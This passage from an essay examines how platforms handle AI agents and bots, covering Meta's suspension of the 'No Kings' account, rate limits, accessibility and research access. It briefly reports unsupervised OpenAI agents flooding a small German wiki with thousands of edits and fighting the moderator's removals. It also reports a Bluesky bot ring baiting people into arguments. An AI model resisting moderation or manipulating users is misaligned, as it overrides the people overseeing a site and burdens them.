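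That evening Stone called the suspension an error and said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently could trigger Meta's automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, points out that Stone then gave a different cause. Stone said Meta had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, quotes Stone as saying that these requests "resembled automated bot traffic". Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that Stone didn't specify which Claude tool it was, who was operating it or what it was doing for the account.

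Outsiders couldn't check the second explanation, though it fits the coalition's statement that the group had posted very little. The coalition asked Meta to release its enforcement logs and disclose any contact with the Trump administration. Legum also asked about such contact and got no answer. He lists several other critics of Trump whose accounts Meta restricted in what it later called mistakes or technical faults. The change of story doesn't prove a political motive, but it makes Meta's explanation harder to trust.

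If Meta is right, reading through an agent was enough to take an account offline, so the museum could lose its account even if its agent can't post. An agent asked to find out what people are saying can open hundreds of profiles in a few minutes, far faster than an employee would. An operator can reduce this risk by having the agent read through the platform's official interface at a steady pace, and by switching it off before a day when losing the account would do the most harm.

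Hiding a whole account from the public is also an odd response to read requests that come too fast. Meta could have slowed the requests or disconnected the tool and left the page online. An automated review found the mistake after about an hour. The coalition wants a person to review every automated action against election-related content within an hour, until the midterm winners take office.

### Who pays for stricter limits?

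Sites that do too little about agents can end up with a lot of work. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reports that unsupervised OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and fought the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. At 20 seconds each, reading 15,000 edits would take 83 hours. X can charge for each post and require approval in advance, but a small wiki has few such options. Larger networks have trouble with bots too. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* describes bots that replied to people's posts in December 2024 to "respectfully disagree", apparently to draw them into arguments.

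Stricter limits also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who can't use a mouse might want an assistant to scroll through X and like posts on request. X allows no exceptions to its ban on automated likes and forbids scripts that operate its website, so they could lose their account for using an accessibility aid. A system that flags traffic for its speed or regularity could also penalize them. Platforms could let people register assistive software, or allow automated likes when the user confirms each one.

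Researchers face other obstacles. X bans scraping, though it makes some allowance for non-commercial research under the EU's Digital Services Act. Academics may also face different limits on sharing data. X's 24-hour deletion rule protects people who regret a post, but it can deprive researchers of evidence such as the Morse-code message to Grok.

Limits on uninvited replies have almost no effect on many useful bots. X's examples include accounts that help people find vaccine appointments and accounts that warn of disasters, and a disaster-warning bot can post without replying to anyone. X requires government users to buy its Enterprise tier, though, which may deter a small public agency. The limits would also block a bot that replied under fraudulent posts to warn readers, along with the spammers. Still, anyone who wants an answer from a bot can mention it, so these limits do much less harm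 than limits on reading or on browser tools.

Careless enforcement can also harm honest bots. astral100, a blog whose author is an AI agent, describes Amebo, a clearly labelled bot that used Claude to answer questions at a conference in 2026. Bluesky suspended it on its first day without explanation and later reinstated it. The blog argues that labels expose honest bots to moderators while unlabelled ones escape. This is a single case from an author with an obvious interest, but a developer who hears of it has less reason to add a label. Bluesky could restore that reason by warning operators before it suspends a labelled bot and giving them a person to appeal to.
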